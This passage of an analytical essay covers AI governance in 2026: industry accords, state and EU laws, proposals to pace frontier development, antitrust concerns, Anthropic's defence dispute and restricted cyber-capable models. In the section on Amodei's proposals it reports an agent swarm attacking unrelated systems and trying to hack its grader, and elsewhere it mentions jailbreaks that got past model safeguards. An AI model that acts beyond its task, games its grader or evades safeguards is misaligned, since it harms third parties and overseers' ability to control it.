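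Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have considered two weeks a serious disadvantage. But a company can drop its own rule as quickly as it made it. Anthropic, for example, changed a setting to replace Claude Code's default of asking before every command.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

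A government task force got 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. A roadmap of technical controls for fields such as cyber and biosecurity is also due by the end of the year, and minimum internal controls are due by the end of January (CFi.CN, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*, 2026). The companies also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

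Four months is therefore a realistic time for the leaders to put a shared procedure in place once they have signed an agreement, but it is probably too short for an autonomy norm. Hiring an auditor costs a large company very little and takes nothing away from its customers. If the leaders had to add a human approval step, they would argue over which actions it covers and lose some buyers. The minimum controls due in January could still include a rule on human approval, but the accord doesn't require one.

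The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines. Google did not sign, so the call does not cover all three leading developers.

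### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control, so a developer must explain how it manages that risk. It may still let its agents act without approval, as long as it describes its policy honestly.

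New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature passed the bill about three months after its introduction. Most of the 22 months were spent waiting for the governor's signature, amending the text and giving companies time to prepare.

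The EU's AI Act contains an autonomy norm. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes ignoring or reversing its output and stopping it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI would need a trained person able to overrule the score. The online shop would probably have no such duty for its coding agent, because changing a checkout page is not listed as a high-risk use.

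The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. Companies had said that the technical standards they needed were late. If so, the delay came from working out what a company must do to comply, which took longer than agreeing on the principle. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, already contained the oversight duty.

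### Enforcement

A regulator may need months to enforce a law after it starts to apply, even in a fast case against a company with a large public product. Campaigners filed complaints against Google in May 2018, in the first week that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, applied. The French regulator fined the company €50 million eight months later.

An approval norm would be easier to check than privacy rules, because anyone can buy an agent, ask it to make a payment and see whether it stops for approval. A breach in a public product could be found within days. Checking the research norm would take longer because it covers developers' internal work, which outside evaluators need access to assess. Anthropic needed about a month to give evaluators access, and METR spent eleven weeks assessing the company's research. Even with a cooperative developer, a first finding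 could therefore take three or four months.

A breach can continue after it is found. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House accord has no penalties for a missed deadline. If an auditor reported in March that one signatory had no working controls, the others could complain in public or stop complying themselves.

### Amodei's proposals to pace the frontier

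The clearest attempt by leading developers to use their lead began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

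He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's forecast leaves little time for the second step. Six to 12 months from mid-September 2026 is between March and September 2027. A bill introduced on the day of the essay that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect at the end of that period.

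Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns his plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through negligence. The speed limit is the closest principle to an autonomy norm, but it concerns research inside the companies and would not change the approval norm for commercial agents.

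### What the proposals mean for China and open weights

Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and argues that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

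That depends on how much of the lead the precautions use up. If each new generation of models were delayed by the full 60 to 90 days, the leaders would lose six to nine months over three generations, as much as their whole lead by most measures. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers would keep working during the wait and followers that learn from the leaders' releases would slow down too. Amodei's answer on China is therefore plausible for a few short waits, but it becomes weaker with each further one unless chip controls also slow the followers.

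Neither the three steps nor the five principles include a separate item on open weights. Evaluators, audits and speed limits all apply to companies that train frontier models, so they don't cover a company that only downloads weights and runs them. Chip controls could delay the next Chinese model, but they do not affect copies of models already released.

Critics disagree about whether the plan is too self-serving or too weak. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, welcomes the admission that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. He also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Their response fits his suspicion that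 the plan is self-serving, but it could equally mean that they shared the concern. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but considers the standards Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company racing to be the best example also pushes its rivals to develop capabilities faster.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure the pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, on text the model has not seen:

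L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. If L is 0.69, e^L is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects major new abilities when L falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes "common limits", levels of loss and other measures that developers would promise not to pass until they reach a stated safety milestone. One milestone could be a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model, in which a checker reads the model's written reasoning. Common limits would be stricter than a waiting period, because a developer that failed to reach the milestone could not go on by waiting longer. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's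 passage in full.

There may be little time to negotiate the numbers. Using OpenAI's own data, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a model series would take 11 months to go from a loss of 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take under seven weeks, which is less time than the companies in the White House accord needed to set their first deadlines.

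Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He also stated the research norm almost word for word, writing that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he thinks limiting loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. The two companies exchanged data within two weeks and agreed on the aim, but they did not agree on a numerical limit.

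### Disagreement over what to measure

Loss is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.69. If the other splits it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.50, and it appears to have passed the limit long ago. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to adjust for, which is true because dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the problem. But the companies would also need a common test text, and OpenAI measured its figures on its own private code.

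A limit on loss also leaves out post-training, which can add about a year's worth of progress to a model with the same loss. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection and two more in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. A developer could deliberately make its base model slightly worse at prediction without losing any ability it cares about. Researchers also keep discovering better methods while the limit is in force, so capabilities could jump when it ends. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for research.

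In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out such a cap. Each company would log every job on its chips, and auditors would check the logs. In their example, the share of computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They warn that a company determined to cheat could get around simple logs, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

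Capability work is hard to define because a researcher who trains a model to make fewer mistakes is working on safety and capability at once. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work, because a loophole does more harm than an unfair classification. They note that counting all of a company's work would be the simplest rule but would leave less computing power for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes measuring how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

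Which company has to slow down first depends on the measure chosen. A limit on loss constrains the company with the best base model, a waiting period constrains the one that relies most on AI for its research, and a cap on research spending constrains the one that spends least on customers. Anthropic's second measure, on oversight of agents, is the only one that directly tracks an autonomy norm. The leaders could settle on it first, since a rule about oversight doesn't require them to agree on how fast AI should advance.

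### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who subscribed to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis written by ChatGPT that summarizes the subscribers' theory that an agreement to limit technical progress works like an agreement to limit output. According to the analysis, the subscribers will find it hard to show that such a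 recent agreement has already harmed them. Even a weak case can delay talks, because lawyers will want to approve every meeting.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

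Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can be used to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but that guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan by issuing a business review letter. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which suggests that companies can't count on quick ones. The same expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

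The experts also raised a 1978 Supreme Court case that matters for the approval norm. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Three developers that agreed never to sell unsupervised agents, because competition would make agents unsafe, would be making a similar argument. A technical standard for how an agent asks for approval before a payment, written by an open standards body, would be easier to defend, because customers could still buy the same capability and rivals could adopt the standard. Such a standard is probably legal without any exemption, though getting a letter to confirm this would add time.

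### Rivalry and the need for government

Companies must show one another sensitive information before they can trust that everyone is keeping to a limit. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's loss data gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic redacted the key evidence in METR's assessment for fear of helping competitors. An agreement on pace would require every signatory to provide that kind of evidence continuously. Evaluators could reduce the exposure by reviewing all the evidence and publishing little of it, provided the other companies trust their findings.

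A government could remove several of these obstacles at once by passing a law that requires an approval step. The law would bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and it would raise no question under competition law because it is not an agreement between competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

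*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Because the administration in 2026 neither granted an exemption nor chose to legislate, the leaders were left with the agreements they could safely make on their own, which so far cover auditors, controls and reporting. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison suits the only autonomy norm that a legislature has passed, which will apply more than six years after its first draft, but not the accord, which took four months from signature to its last deadline.

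## What happens to a norm when a rival offers the alternative

If norms depend on the leading developers' technical advantage, a norm should fail soon after customers can get the same capability from a rival that doesn't follow it. Three events in 2026 allow a rough test. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and later kept a model with unusual hacking skills from the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights for safety reasons.

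### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

Until February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the classified systems where the US military does its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By excluding autonomous weapons, Anthropic applied a version of the weapons norm through its contracts as a supplier.

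The Department of War wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. But he added that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, so his objection could have lapsed as the technology improved.

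The department would accept only the limits already in American law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military would never be held hostage by "the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in fully autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to longform.social. In public, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid the use of such weapons than about whether to use them now.

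Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence contracts. Other suppliers moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepts "all lawful use" of its Grok model |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February to relax its limits |
| 25 February | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opens talks with the department |
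| 27 February | Anthropic misses the deadline, Hegseth announces the designation, and OpenAI announces a deal within hours |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal letter |
| 1 May | The department announces agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then included xAI |

The department therefore had a willing replacement four days before the deadline, but it took far longer to stop using Claude. Hegseth allowed six months for the change, while the military was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran, according to Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to supply the models at nominal cost in the meantime. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 25 September that a ruling let the department "continue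 to remove" Claude, so the removal was apparently still unfinished after almost seven months. Anthropic lost its bargaining power as soon as another supplier was willing to replace it, long before that supplier could do all the work.

The break-point formula doesn't explain this switch well. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected a single government mission. If so, they hardly hindered the department's daily work. The department objected to a supplier having a veto, and would probably have objected to the same terms for a better model.

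The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier in this way. A federal judge in California found in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considers authorized. Developers can enforce norms on a closed model because they control it, and the appeals court accepted that control as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

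### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that Altman urged the department not to designate Anthropic a risk while he was negotiating a contract for OpenAI.

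The contract is weaker than the stated aim. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control over a weapon, this clause would not forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this claim appears to be wrong.

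OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the model only on cloud servers, keeps its own safety software in place, and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Restricting the model to the cloud would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle receive its targets from a server.

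OpenAI gave up a supplier's unconditional ban on certain uses but kept part of its substance. How much the other companies kept is unclear. DefenseScoop reports that the agreements announced in May allow "lawful operational use", and Senator Warren's office complains in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department has released no meaningful information about the agreements' guardrails. These agreements are not evidence that a supplier's model has directed a fully autonomous weapon.

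Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might have kept the exclusion by refusing together, but they had no agreement to do so. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that a senior official was confident the developers other than Anthropic would accept the department's terms, though people close to the talks were less sure. Even if all three had refused, the department would still have had xAI's Grok. xAI was also bidding in the department's contest for autonomous drone software. The only other frontier developer bidding was OpenAI, whose bid was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions and excluded drone control and target selection.

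### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The model could turn software flaws into complete attacks without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this ability one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restriction. The norm was that defenders should get such a model before attackers do. A rival can undermine this norm in the same way as an autonomy norm, even though this one limited who could use a capability and an autonomy norm limits what an agent may do alone.

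OpenAI had comparable ability within weeks. AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber capability that April from two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI also restricted access. Both companies have standing rules that require users to register for advanced cyber work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic also changed its own approach, releasing a public model that restricted what users could ask it to do instead of who could use it. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 63 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, with almost the same general score and with safeguards meant to block harmful cyber requests. Someone then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that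 both models had returned and that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

An open-weight model with skills similar to those of Mythos Preview became available about five months after it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview launched, and published its weights 14 days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that comparable models had "now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models.

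Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers consider Z.ai's models unsafe. But independent tests of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, also suggest weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, The Next Web reported.

"Comparable" is a generous description of GLM-5.3's skills. The developer's own results, on Z.ai's model page for GLM-5.3, show a model that equals the leaders at triggering known bugs but is well behind at building attacks from them:

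| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, triggering a known bug | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building an attack | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 130 | 247 | 293 |

With four extra hours, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks and Fable 5 solved 66 more. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at building attacks, and on this evidence GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up in that skill by August. The lag was therefore longer than the 143 days between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

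The restriction still did much of what Anthropic wanted. Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although they would also have needed time to repair them. A temporary norm like this can achieve its purpose even if a rival eventually makes it useless.

Safeguards on the leaders' models also turned away some customers with good reasons to use them. Hugging Face needed help investigating a breach of its computer systems by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leaders on narrow cyber tasks, but it was more useful to Hugging Face because it did the work.

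Restricted access has become common only among developers of closed models. Anthropic has invited other companies and governments to help set a shared standard for cyber safeguards. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but the framework reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service, it held back the weights for a safety evaluation. It said that the model's cyber skills had developed "faster than we expected" during post-training. Z.ai tested the model for two weeks with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai published the weights on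 28 August, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026).

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that the management of open-weight risks in China is "becoming more sophisticated".

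The practical effect was small, since Z.ai waited only three days longer than Moonshot had in July. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after offering the model as a service, and didn't describe the wait as a safety measure. Z.ai had also announced the length of its delay in advance and released the weights on schedule, so the episode doesn't show whether a bad test result would have stopped the release.

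Most of the added protection stayed on Z.ai's servers, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the downloaded model. The security review in its licence applies only to very large hosting companies, so it would not affect a criminal group.

Z.ai argued that openness helps defenders. In the statement quoted by Axios, it said an open world "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. That could help volunteers who maintain widely used programs but may never get into a programme like Glasswing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both could be right, because the same tool can help one team fix a flaw and another exploit it on machines that have not yet been updated.

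No rival put much pressure on Z.ai during the delay. The best-known downloadable alternative, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had scored 32% on ExploitBench, against GLM-5.3's 54%. Nobody knows whether Z.ai would have kept waiting if Moonshot had published an equally capable model on the third day. Z.ai may also have hoped to discourage regulation. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Still, the case shows that a follower won't always publish as soon as it can, even without an agreement with the leaders.

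### Clauses that let leaders relax their safeguards

Leading developers had planned for a rival that releases a dangerous model without similar protection. The frameworks in which they describe how they handle severe risks have included clauses for this situation:

| Framework | What may allow weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
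| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None stated |

Each company's policy leaves it a choice. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, and Google's adoption of some protections "may depend on" what others do. Anthropic went further in February 2026, the month of its dispute with the defence department. It rewrote its policy, dropping its promise to hold back development if its safeguards were not ready and separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

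The main argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the harm a company adds to what would happen anyway. If anyone can download a model that writes working attacks, a leader that blocks the same requests prevents fewer attacks but still turns away defenders such as Hugging Face. A company with strict safeguards may also lose customers to the careless rival, and therefore some of its influence over how the industry behaves. Publishing a clause at least lets people know in advance when the company might change course.

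This argument depends on how close the rival's model is. GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and Fable 5 solved 181. If Anthropic had removed Fable 5's cyber safeguards because GLM-5.3 was available, attackers would have gained a model that solved 72% more tasks, so the marginal risk would still have been large. Under OpenAI's conditions, a gap of this size should rule out a major reduction in safeguards, but OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

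The clauses could also set off a chain of reductions. Suppose three leading developers, including OpenAI, have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI's condition would let it drop to 3, but not to 2, because its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The other two leaders could then cite both OpenAI and the rival to justify weakening their own.

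In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, each firm holds back for fear that the other will retaliate. A clause that lets OpenAI loosen its rules if a rival does makes that threat public, which might deter Google from dropping a safeguard that OpenAI also finds expensive. The threat is less useful against Z.ai, which loses little if OpenAI loosens its rules and may gain customers while those rules stay in place.

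Anthropic's public response to GLM-5.3 presented Anthropic's stronger safeguards as an advantage over Z.ai, which is some evidence that a leader won't always relax its safeguards when a follower catches up. The clauses that let developers relax safeguards in response to a rival concern severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not require human approval of an agent's ordinary actions. If developers attached a similar clause to a norm requiring that approval, they could invoke it almost immediately, because unsupervised agents for everyday work are already widely available.

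### How norms spread

The argument so far has been about how defection spreads, but political scientists have also described how norms spread. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the best-known account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a norm. Once enough have joined, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" begins, in which other states follow to look legitimate and be accepted by their peers. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted.

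Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted a norm. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical ones. In their example, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

Developers can adopt or abandon a norm through the kind of chain reaction that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of ten developers, each might be willing to adopt a restriction once a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first developer's decision persuades the next, and eventually all ten adopt it. If the developer that needed one predecessor now needs two, only the first adopts it.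 Ten developers that already follow a norm could abandon it in the same way. A small difference in one company's attitude can therefore decide the outcome, which makes these chain reactions hard to predict.

The defence dispute looks more like a cascade of companies accepting the buyer's terms. xAI agreed on 23 February, OpenAI four days later, and by 1 May the department had eight agreements. But the companies may not have been copying one another, since they all faced the same large customer, which had just shown what it would do to a supplier that refused. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms can spread through money and punishment as well as praise and shame, and here the money and punishment favoured the department's terms.

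The norm of limiting hacking skills has spread slowly among developers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August. These may be the start of a shared expectation that developers should address dangerous cyber skills before a release, but they could equally be separate responses to the same fear of regulation. Z.ai's measure was also much weaker, since anyone could download a model with strong hacking skills two weeks later.

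A cascade would also have to reach far more than a third of developers. A state that gives up mines makes the ground it controls safer, whatever other states do. But if nine of ten developers keep their hacking models from the public and the tenth publishes its weights, attackers everywhere can use the tenth model. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, every developer capable of building such a model is therefore a critical actor. The approval norm is useful even when only some companies follow it, because a company that keeps a reviewer gets some protection even if its competitors have none.

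The history of the mine ban gives some support to both accounts. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so the alternative was available from the start, yet most members kept to the ban for more than 25 years. In 2025 the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. Members can keep to a norm for decades if they see little use for the alternative, but several can leave quickly when they feel endangered.

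### Whether peers break norms before followers do

In two of the three cases, a company close to the frontier had an alternative before any open-weight follower did:

| Norm | Peer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers exclude fully autonomous weapons | xAI accepted the buyer's terms four days before the deadline, and OpenAI signed within hours of it | None needed |
| Only vetted defenders get advanced hacking skills | OpenAI had similar skills within 23 days but kept some restrictions | Z.ai published weights after 143 days with weak safeguards |
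| New weights wait for a safety review | No equivalent release in 14 days | No equivalent release in 14 days |

xAI is the hardest company to classify. Axios counted it among the frontier developers in February, though it was not one of the three clear leaders in December. Treating it as a follower with a closed service would not change the timing much, because OpenAI's deal came only four days later. The approval norm for coding agents fits the same pattern, since Anthropic itself stopped asking before every command.

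Peers can move sooner because they already have the capability and only need to change their terms. They also tend to break a norm less completely. OpenAI kept some limits on military use and hacking, and a regulator or customer can still ask it to restore others. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it could no longer restrict the copies.

Customers therefore have no alternative to the leaders' terms for at most as long as followers lag behind, and for less time if a peer abandons the norm first. Suppose, for illustration, that each peer has a 10% chance of defecting in any month. The chance that two peers both hold out for five months is 0.9^10, or 35%. For four peers it is 0.9^20, or 12%. If one defection makes the next more likely, the norm may collapse faster after the first breach than these figures suggest. If a public agreement lowers the monthly risk to 2%, the chance that two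 peers both hold out for five months rises from 35% to 82%.

A norm can last after a rival offers the alternative. Anthropic kept its cyber safeguards after GLM-5.3 appeared, and most members of the mine ban stayed in it although other countries never joined. But once customers have an alternative, the norm depends on the leader's willingness to lose some of them or on those customers having a reason to stay.

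## Calculating the window

The leaders have enough time for a norm if it takes effect before customers can get an equally capable agent without it. The window is the sum of three periods:

window = head start + forward lag + product time

The head start runs from the day a leader first uses the capability internally to the day it announces it. The forward lag runs from the announcement to the day a follower publishes weights with the same capability. Product time is how long someone then needs to turn those weights into a working autonomous agent. The slack is the time to spare once the norm is in force:

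slack = window − delay − norm time

The delay runs from the first internal use to the day somebody starts work on the norm, and the norm time runs from that day until the norm takes effect. A slack of −3 means customers will have had the alternative for three months when the norm takes effect.

The private months before the announcement help leaders only if they are used to start work. If leaders wait until the day of the announcement, the delay equals the head start and cancels it out.

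The calculation takes five steps:

1. Name the work that a rival's agent must do well enough to win customers from the leaders.
2. Check whether a downloadable model can already do it. If so, the window has closed or will close as soon as someone builds the product.
3. Find the dates of the leaders' first internal use and of the announcement.
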